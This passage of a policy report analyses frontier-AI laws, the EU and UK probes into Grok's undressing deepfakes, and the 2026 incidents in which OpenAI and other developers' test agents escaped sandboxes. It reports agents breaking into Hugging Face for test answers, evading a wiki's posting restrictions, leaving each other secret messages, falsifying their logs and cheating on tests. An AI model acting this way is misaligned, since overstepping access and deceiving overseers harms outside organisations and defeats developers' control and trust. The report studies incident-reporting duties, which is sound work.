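The two start dates in Illinois come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed text sets no later date for incident reports, so they should be due from 2027.

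The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving this report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the state the redacted version, so officials may not see the passages that would matter most in an investigation.

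An audit like this would have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute because an independent person with access to the evidence would have had to sign a conclusion. The auditor could have asked for the drafts of the disputed passage, the results of the autonomy tests and any internal advice on whether the safeguards were necessary. The audit might still have come months after the release, and the company would have chosen and paid the auditor.

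*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the audit checks a company against its own promises. The audit would not establish whether those promises were strong enough. It also covers only the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and related disclosures. Incident reporting is in another section, so an auditor might not check whether the company had failed to report an incident.

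### Development or only deployment

All three laws also apply to models that the public cannot use. The transparency report is not due until deployment, but the framework must cover internal use, and a critical safety incident can involve a model that is never released. If a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027 that an unreleased model has been deceiving its monitoring system in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, it must report the incident in Illinois and New York by 9 a.m. on 4 March and in California by 16 March.

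The New York deadline applies only if someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in that state. A model that runs only on computers in California, for staff in California, would fall outside the RAISE Act until that happens.

New York and Illinois also require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. The company gives its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, so the filing is closer to a registration than a safety assessment. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. None of the laws requires state approval before training or release.

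### Federal attempts to override the states

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order's stated aim was to avoid "50 discordant" state standards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not repeal any state law; that would take a valid federal law or a court ruling. The Justice Department has since taken part in xAI's case against Colorado's law on automated decisions.

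Congress had still not passed a replacement by July 2026. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three state laws as "essentially a national framework" because the largest developers operate in all three states.

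California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and if a court strikes down one provision, the others survive. All three laws let the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own, but Illinois will do so only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. According to MultiState, New York's decision to cover only models with a connection to the state may help it in court. That could matter because xAI complained that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders.

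The three laws share most of their definitions, so a developer can use one framework and one transparency report for all of them. But from January 2027 one incident could require reports to three states with two different deadlines, which is a reasonable argument for a single federal law. If that law removed the state duties without replacing them, companies would save some paperwork and American officials would have much less information.

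### Letting companies write the standard

The states chose this design partly because nobody yet knows which safety measures work best. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to start with transparency and gather evidence for later regulation. If lawmakers had written specific tests into the statute in 2025, some would probably be out of date already. A company can revise its framework much faster than a legislature can amend a law, and its engineers know its models best.

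The drawback is that companies doing similar work can have very different duties. METR compared the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development. Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covered manipulation and misalignment. SB 53 now makes large developers address the same ten topics, but they can still promise very different things about each.

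A company also takes on more legal risk by promising more. OpenAI was accused of breaking its framework because the framework mentioned misalignment safeguards. If a competitor had promised only to "consider appropriate measures", it could have released the same model with the same protections, and critics could not have accused it of breaking a promise. Company lawyers will notice this and may, over time, replace specific commitments with vague ones, which would make the frameworks safer for companies and less useful to everyone else.

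Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, complained that the law sets a low standard because a company can keep its framework in place by "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". He is right about the standard, but the law still helped in his own case. It required OpenAI to publish both its framework and a summary of its assessment, so a small outside group could compare them within days. In 2025 OpenAI could have departed from the same framework without breaking this law.

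The design would work better with two additions. The first is a minimum content for frameworks, such as the EU code's requirement that companies define measurable risk tiers and consider four named risks. Like the state laws, the code lets companies decide what level of risk is acceptable, but it gives them less freedom to ignore a risk altogether. The second is a requirement to monitor models during training and evaluation, which OpenAI itself has asked California to adopt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

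The other addition is a rule for ambiguous promises. When an insurance policy is unclear, American courts usually interpret it in the policyholder's favor, because the insurer wrote it and could have been clearer. SB 53 contains no similar rule for frameworks. If it did, a developer that found an ambiguity would have good reason to correct it before releasing a model and gain little by pointing it out afterwards.

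## Grok on X: a new feature and the assessment the EU asked for

X, the social media platform formerly called Twitter, had built in an AI chatbot called Grok, and around the turn of 2026 people used it to make strangers in photographs appear undressed. The European Commission is asking whether a required assessment existed at all. Its case falls under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had published its assessment, and the argument was about what OpenAI had promised.

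### A yearly assessment and an extra one

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on "very large online platforms", and the Commission has designated X as one. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) requires such a platform to assess the systemic risks that come from its service, from "related systems" or from how people use them. Systemic risk has a wider meaning here than in the AI Act. It includes the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's mental well-being, whether or not AI is involved.

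The platform must carry out this assessment at least once a year and before deploying "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks, a phrase the DSA does not define. Article 35 requires the platform to reduce the risks it has found, and an independent auditor checks its compliance every year.

Under Article 42, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, the platform must send its report to the Commission and its national regulator "without undue delay upon completion". It has until three months after receiving the auditor's report to publish its own. The Commission should therefore learn of an extra assessment around the time of the launch, but the public might not see it for many months.

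### The "edit image" button

X has added Grok to its platform in stages since 2024, with tools that write text, make images and add context to users' posts, according to the Commission's press release, which IT-Online reprinted. On 19 September 2025, before the sexualised images spread, the Commission sent X questions about Grok, including some about antisemitic posts the chatbot had produced that year.

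The complaints about images followed the launch of an "edit image" button, which let users alter pictures they found online by entering prompts such as "remove her clothes", according to a news report on LexisNexis. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) lists celebrities, politicians and, reportedly, minors among the people depicted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days (Particle.news' *EU Opens Formal DSA Probe Into X's Grok Over Sexualized Deepfakes*). The group also estimated that Grok made 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Commission says only that some of the content "may amount to" child sexual abuse material.

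X first responded at the start of January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). Punishing those users would be reasonable, but it does not settle whether X complied with the DSA, because Article 34 requires the platform to consider in advance how people will use its service.

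On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. It was a precaution, since the Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok (The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*). Any drafts, emails and file dates that X had not already deleted could show whether it assessed the button before the launch or only after the outcry.

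### What the Commission is investigating

The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it carried out an "ad hoc risk assessment" and sent it to the Commission before deployment. This reading is slightly stricter than the DSA's wording, which requires X to do the assessment before deployment but only requires it to send the report without undue delay. The Commission also extended a 2023 investigation to cover X's plan to use a Grok-based system to choose which posts people see.

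heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reported as a fact that X had made no assessment before adding Grok. The Commission has not gone that far, and says that opening proceedings "does not prejudge its outcome". X might have written nothing, or written an assessment and kept it, or decided that Grok's features were not likely to have a critical impact and so needed no extra assessment.

The Commission can check its own files for a report from X, so the harder question is probably whether X had to submit one, and for which feature. An assessment of a chatbot that answers questions would be of little use in judging a button that edits photographs of strangers. X could argue that no single addition since 2024 was critical if it treats each one as a small step from the last.

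That argument would be weak for the button. Apps that undress people in photographs had spread for years and repeatedly caused scandals, as Köver (2026) recounts in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an article on the AI Act's ban on such tools, which took effect on 2 December. X added a similar feature to a platform where users could publish the results immediately. A team assessing the button could easily have foreseen the misuse.

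### What X's published reports leave out

None of X's three annual reports mentions or assesses Grok as a risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The omission is much harder to excuse in the 2025 report than in the first two. The first dates from 2023, before the deployments the Commission describes, and the second covers the service as it stood on 30 June 2024, according to X's *TIUC DSA SRA Report 2024*. X could still have written a separate assessment of Grok without publishing it.

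Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system. X therefore had to include all three in its assessment, even though it could argue that Grok is a separate product. She wants the Commission to state clearly what counts as a related system, because otherwise a platform could leave a risky product out of its assessment by treating it as someone else's.

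The reports also cover child sexual abuse material in general. One calls it a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls sufficient. Vergnolle found that X's discussion of protecting minors was mostly about limiting children's access to the platform and checking ages, which does not protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads.

The Commission has since given some idea of what it expects from these assessments in its preliminary findings of 3 December against Meta, which concern scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) criticises Meta for not properly assessing how severe and likely the risk was, or the specific tactics that scammers repeatedly used. Meta can still contest the findings. If the Commission applied the same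 standard to X, a general rating of "low risk" would hardly be enough without some analysis of what people could ask Grok to do.

Outsiders have had trouble checking even the older reports. The Commission refused a request for X's 2023 risk assessment, including the passages X had blacked out in the published version. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission should have examined the document instead of presuming it was confidential. She closed the case on 7 May 2026 and regretted that the Commission had not followed her recommendation (Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*).

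### What X corrected, and why

X restricted the creation of explicit images in January, before the EU opened its proceedings, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X*. Heise reported that the Commission saw no need for immediate action when it opened the case because X had kept adjusting Grok's filters that month. The Commission could still impose interim measures if X did not make meaningful changes.

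No regulator seems to have ordered these restrictions. The most likely cause is the public outcry that preceded them, but X also knew by then that regulators in the UK and the EU were taking an interest and could fine it. The assessment duty may have helped by making the threat of a fine credible. It did not serve its intended purpose of making the company find the problem before the launch.

X added restrictions within weeks, so it could probably have added at least some of them beforehand. OpenAI and Google already blocked requests to show a person naked, although Köver notes that users can get round the blocks. Staffing may partly explain why X didn't act earlier. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that the Washington Post reported and Vergnolle cites. By the last quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly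 users.

The correction was also incomplete. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, the chatbot's own website, and people were publicly sharing guides to getting round the restrictions (Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026)). The DSA duty applies to X as a platform, so it is less certain that X had to assess what happened on a separate site. Lawsuits may be a stronger incentive there than the DSA. SpaceX, the parent company of Grok's developer xAI, estimated the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing.

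### The British investigation

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a case on 12 January, two weeks before the Commission. Since March 2025, the Online Safety Act has required platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and to update that assessment before making a significant change. Ofcom is examining whether X updated its assessment before "introducing or modifying the Grok feature", as the law firm Katten puts it in *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*.

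| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| What requires an extra assessment | A function likely to have a critical impact on the risks | A significant change to the service |
| Who receives it | The Commission and the Irish regulator, on completion | Ofcom, if it formally asks |
| Grok outside X | Covered only if it is part of X's service or a related system | Outside Ofcom's case |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

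The British trigger seems easier to meet, since a change can be significant without being critical. But a platform that has written no assessment can go unnoticed until Ofcom asks for one. Ofcom declined to say whether X had submitted one, but confirmed that it had not penalised X for failing to complete one (Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X Twitter under the Online Safety Act*).

Ofcom said in February that the law limits its ability to investigate illegal images made by standalone chatbots, and that its case does not include xAI (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026)). The UK's privacy regulator has opened a separate investigation.

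Ofcom's case led X to fix one fault, which sometimes let accounts without a verified adult user see pornography that X had restricted by age. X fixed it immediately after investigators raised it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. In October, Ofcom stopped investigating X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content. The illegal content part of the case still includes the risk assessment, and Ofcom was still gathering evidence.

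### Ten months without a finding

The Commission had not decided the Grok case by early December 2026, and it does not seem to have issued preliminary findings, accepted binding commitments or imposed a fine in it. The Commission did fine X €120 million in December 2025, but for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and insufficient data access for researchers, not for Grok. In July 2026 it accepted the changes X planned after that fine (dpa-AFX, *EU-Verfahren*, 2026). In September the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to have a court annul the fine (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

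The Commission promised to treat the Grok investigation as a priority but set no public deadline. The investigation behind the €120 million fine took two years. The Meta case opened in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. At that pace, X would receive preliminary findings in about September 2028, but the order to preserve Grok documents expires at the end of this month. The Commission should extend the order unless it already has the evidence it needs.

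Vergnolle argues that the outcome will show whether the DSA can work in harder cases, such as disinformation, since few people dispute that child sexual abuse material is illegal. She also asks whether the EU needed a new ban on undressing tools more than enforcement of its existing law. The ban's advantage over the assessment duty is that a regulator can enforce it without deciding what "critical impact" means. But the ban covers only one known misuse, while a good assessment might also help with new ones.

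### A new model behind the same button

The DSA's extra assessment depends on a platform deploying a function, but the risk depends heavily on the model and filters behind it. Suppose X assesses an image-editing button in March, and in the developers' tests the model refuses 990 of 1,000 requests to undress somebody. In November, without announcing it or changing the button, they switch to a model that makes better pictures but refuses only 900 of those requests, so ten times as many succeed.

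X could argue that replacing the model deployed no new function, and leave the matter to its next yearly assessment. The Commission could reply that a function is what people can do with a tool, regardless of what the feature is called. The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better, but "deploying functionalities" describes a launch more naturally than a model replacement. Even if that reading prevailed, the Commission could act on it only after learning that the model had changed.

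X's recommender system, which selects posts for users' feeds, raises a similar problem. The feed already existed when X announced that Grok would help choose its posts. The Commission is examining this change under the general duty to assess the recommender's risks, while its allegation about a missing ad hoc report concerns "Grok's functionalities". The Commission could add the change to its case promptly because X had made it public.

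Frequent updates also make the evidence harder to use. X changed Grok's filters repeatedly in January, so a prompt that produced an illegal image on one day might have failed a week later. A Model Report under the EU's code of practice would cover material changes to the model, but it may include little detail on an individual button on a platform.

A platform could deal with much of this by running the same set of abusive requests before every change to the model or filters, and recording the results with the date and version. A clear fall in refusals would require a new assessment, while harmless updates could go ahead. The tests are easy to automate, but they would miss tricks that users had not yet invented. The platform would have to keep adding new tricks to the set, starting with those in guides that are already public.

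## The 2026 OpenAI incidents: which reports were owed

In the Grok case, regulators are asking whether X assessed a feature before launching it. The 2026 OpenAI incidents raised questions about the duties that apply after something goes wrong. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, got into other organisations' computers and websites, and lawyers disagreed about whether OpenAI had to report this to any authority.

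### What happened and who found it

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had detected a break-in by an AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI said the intruders were its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to an isolated environment, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

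Two earlier episodes came to light in September. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents had accessed DSEwiki, a dormant German-language wiki for programmers. They had permission to read the site but not to post on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). They got round the restriction and, as Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reported, left about 18,000 messages. Outside researchers found the messages, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Its leadership had known about it for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

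The other episode, also in May, involved RubyGems, an online registry of software. On 11 September, independent researchers published an account alleging that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. OpenAI was not the first to inform the public in any of these three cases.

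Other developers had similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU is examining a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three organisations. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The same paper describes another OpenAI case, in which an agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised for waiting until it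 had finished its own investigation.

### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August, a committee of the California legislature held a hearing on the Hugging Face break-in. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, told it that the incident "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", and three of the four parts of that definition require actual harm:

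| Part of the definition | What was present | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, or theft of, a model's weights that causes death or injury | Nothing reported | Interference with the weights, and an injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Some cost to Hugging Face | Harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Arguably, a loss of control | An injury |
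| Deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Disputed |

Only the fourth part could have applied. It has three conditions, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the incident met all of them.

One condition is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evaluation organisation METR published its findings in late August, after the hearing. According to Mission Local, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. The case for deception was therefore much stronger than when Snow testified.

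The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this as excluding OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the wording. The exclusion better fits a test in April, in which a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from its closed environment and get in touch. Mythos did so and then also found a way to reach the wider internet, so even in that test, part of its behaviour may have gone beyond what the test was meant to elicit.

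Finally, the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. The incident caused limited monetary harm and injured nobody, so it was far from a disaster with 50 victims. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. A regulator could reasonably treat this as evidence that a much more harmful attack had become more likely.

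The Office of Emergency Services was right about the three parts that require harm, but it should have explained its view of the fourth more fully, particularly after METR's findings. Its spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company, which is true but does not explain which condition the Hugging Face incident failed to meet. If the fourth part applied, and OpenAI knew of the deception when it made its announcement on 21 July, OpenAI's report was due by 5 August.

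The wiki and RubyGems incidents fit the definition even less well. Nobody was hurt, so again they could qualify only through deception, and SB 53 counts only deception of the developer. At the wiki, the agents deceived the website's security systems. Agents that openly ignore OpenAI's instructions may not be deceiving the company.

The laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition as California's, so their shorter 72-hour deadline, which starts to apply in January, would not have required a report on any incident outside that definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly qualified. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his broader bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 at the time but have since called for strengthening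 SB 53.

### Whether the EU would call them serious incidents

The EU's AI Act defines a reportable incident more broadly than California does. Its definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), has no minimum number of victims and includes indirect harm, but it requires a harm on the Act's list.

Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act's definition covers the Hugging Face break-in, because it caused no death, injury or serious harm to property. The definition might still cover it if the agents obtained personal data from people in the EU, because that could have breached privacy law, which protects a fundamental right. Whether it did would depend on what data they reached and whose obligations the break-in breached. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

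The answer is simpler under the Commission's guidance, which also counts serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. The Hugging Face incident was a cybersecurity breach in any ordinary sense, and the code of practice gives signatories five days to report one. However, the guidance is not binding, as Fischer and Presta note. Its best-known examples, an intruder stealing a model's weights and a model copying itself elsewhere, are failures to keep the model itself secure. OpenAI could argue that a model's attack on another company is a different kind of event, but that would be a narrow reading, since the agents had to breach OpenAI's own containment first.

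The wiki incident is harder to classify. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that none of the listed harms clearly fits. The closest may be serious harm to property. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems gives the example of property that is no longer usable for its purpose, and 18,000 unwanted messages could make a website hard to use. But the site was dormant, and an editor can usually remove text from a wiki, so it would be hard to call the harm serious.

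Whether a report was owed for RubyGems depends on disputed facts. OpenAI says the agents did nothing harmful. The researchers' account suggests the agents may have tried to exploit a flaw and failed. If so, the episode was a near miss, which the Act does not require providers to report.

### Whether the duty covers a model still in testing

Even if the Hugging Face break-in was serious enough, OpenAI might not have had to report it. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI was testing the agents and had not released the more capable model. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident therefore probably falls outside the reporting duty.

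The Act's definitions support him. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains that the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider is somebody who places such a model on the market. If OpenAI never intended to sell the research model, it may not have been that model's provider.

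The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials, in which a provider tries out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents did reach the real world, but OpenAI did not plan to test them on Hugging Face. The wording therefore allows the odd result that a company has more duties when it plans a real-world test than when it loses control of a laboratory test.

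The Commission takes a broader view. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. The code of practice also covers the whole lifecycle, and its signatories test models at set points during training. Neither the code nor a statement to a journalist can extend the Act, but parts of the Act support this reading. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. A company must also notify the Commission when it learns that a model will cross the computing threshold, which it often knows before training starts. These duties would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model until it went on sale.

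The two positions are easiest to reconcile for a model that eventually reaches the market. The provider then has to show that it managed the risks during development, and the AI Office can look back at what happened. The exemption is harder to overcome for a research model that never reaches the market. OpenAI's descriptions leave some doubt about which kind of model was involved. In July it called the more capable model "pre-release", which suggests that a release might follow, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI has described the model chiefly responsible as an internal research model that it never released.

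The model's training history could also matter, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one main training run as the same model. If the research model came from the same training run as one already on sale, OpenAI would have difficulty relying on an exemption for models that have not reached the market. The AI Office could ask OpenAI for that history.

OpenAI's position is weaker still because one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, a fact noted in European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, so it should not cover tests of a model already on sale, even if the provider has switched off some filters for the test. The reporting duty is also broadly worded. The passage quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* requires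 providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents" and does not limit this to incidents that a released model caused alone.

A provider should not be able to avoid a report simply by running an unreleased model alongside a released one. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model carried out most of the break-in, which would matter if the break-in would have happened in the same way without GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI has the logs needed to check this.

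*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The incident probably was reportable, because it involved a released model, provided that the break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. The warning about future incidents is also justified. If a developer tested only an unreleased research model next year and it broke into a similar company, the developer would have a much better argument for not reporting the incident, although the model would probably be more capable than any on sale and might have fewer safeguards.

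The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that experts disagree about how far the AI Office's powers reach before a model's release, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment of sale. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation may force the Commission to set out its interpretation of the Act in a formal decision, which the companies could challenge in court.

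### What OpenAI filed

OpenAI appears to have treated the three incidents differently:

| Incident | Who found it | OpenAI's report to the AI Office | Filing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Filed | Not given in the coverage |
| The wiki, from May | Outside researchers | Filed, according to the Commission's statement on 7 September | The Commission declined to say |
| RubyGems, May | Outside researchers | No formal report as of 18 September | None |

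OpenAI knew by 21 July at the latest that its models had broken into Hugging Face. If the five-day deadline in the code applied, OpenAI's initial report was due by 26 July. Euractiv confirms that the company notified the AI Office but does not give the date, so outsiders cannot tell whether the report was on time. The AI Office later decided that the material it had received was insufficient and demanded more.

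The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent an incident report. The Next Web, The Brussels Times and ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) all linked the report to the wiki. Regnier said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take. He did not say which provision OpenAI had filed the report under.

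Euractiv, however, wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The other outlets' direct quotations from Regnier do not name the wiki, so somebody may have misunderstood which incident the report concerned. He more likely meant the wiki, since three outlets understood him that way. The Commission could remove the doubt by publishing the subject and date of each report it receives.

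The filing date matters most for the wiki episode. If it was a reportable cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning that its models were involved, and its leadership reportedly knew for weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incident. If it was not a serious incident, OpenAI had no deadline and reported it voluntarily. Hennis suggests that a narrow reading of the law would have fit poorly with the company's promise that same week to disclose more. The code's assurance that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing may also have made it easier to file.

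A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. The published facts do not establish that the Act required one, although Euractiv and Soares both say it did. Euractiv itself notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident has to be, and the published accounts establish no harm. OpenAI may well have been entitled not to file, but the AI Office still learned more from independent researchers than from OpenAI, which it supervises.

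Anthropic also gave the AI Office documents about its own incident voluntarily, according to Constantin, and the AI Office found these insufficient too.

### Whether companies should report near misses

A threshold based on actual harm keeps the number of reports low and is useful when the harm would otherwise stay hidden. For example, a model that gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group could injure many people before anyone outside the company connected the cases. Such a threshold is less useful when the harm is obvious. Arnold and Llerena point out that if companies report only mass deaths or enormous damage, the government will already know about most of the incidents. It would still learn details from the reports, but too late to prevent the harm.

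A duty to report near misses could have alerted authorities before the Hugging Face breach. An internal OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Neither event had harmed anyone, so neither clearly required a report. If the law had covered near misses, a regulator could have asked in June, several weeks before the breach, what OpenAI had done to fix the problem, and OpenAI would have had to answer. The question might not have made the company act, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that it had missed or failed to act on several such signs.

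An early, anonymised warning could also have helped other developers. Anthropic and Google also had models that reached real companies' systems during tests. A warning might have led them to check their test environments, though they might have assumed their precautions were better. The code's rule on near misses involving similar models can help a company only if it hears about those near misses.

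Researchers had argued for wider reporting before the summer. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that "could have caused harm" as incidents. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on whether officials would learn something new about a risk from the event, for example because it reveals an unexpected ability or a security failure. They also criticize the deception test in the state laws, because a developer has to report the facts only if an agent deceived it, and officials often need those facts to tell whether it did.

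The main practical objection to requiring reports of near misses is their volume. Arnold and Llerena note METR's finding that models "routinely" try to cheat on its hardest tests. If every attempt counted as a near miss, a developer running thousands of agents could send in hundreds of reports a week, and a small agency might overlook the one that mattered. The rule should therefore require individual reports only for near misses that meet a clear threshold, and periodic summaries of the rest. For example, the summary could cover cases where a model cheats on a test inside its own environment, but a case where it leaves that environment should have its own report.

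Confidentiality is a stronger reason to limit publication than to limit reporting to a regulator. An account of how agents escaped could help attackers, particularly before the affected companies have fixed the flaw, and it may contain trade secrets. A regulator can keep these details private while warning the companies at risk. But too much secrecy would lose much of the benefit of reporting. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of internal use, because the federal government may be better able to act on a threat to national security. The EU's AI Act does let the Commission arrange confidential exchanges with other countries.

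The most difficult objection to a wider duty to report is that it could lead companies to look less hard for problems. A developer that runs fewer tests or keeps fewer logs will find fewer near misses to report. Laseter, quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), warns that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reporting and leave governments knowing less. OpenAI published a good deal about the Hugging Face incident that California had not required.

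But voluntary disclosure has an incentive problem too, because the companies that reveal the most attract most of the criticism. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that the other developers' silence did not show that they had had none. By September, Google had confirmed that it had also had containment failures. A duty to disclose that applied to every large developer would at least stop companies from gaining an advantage by keeping quiet.

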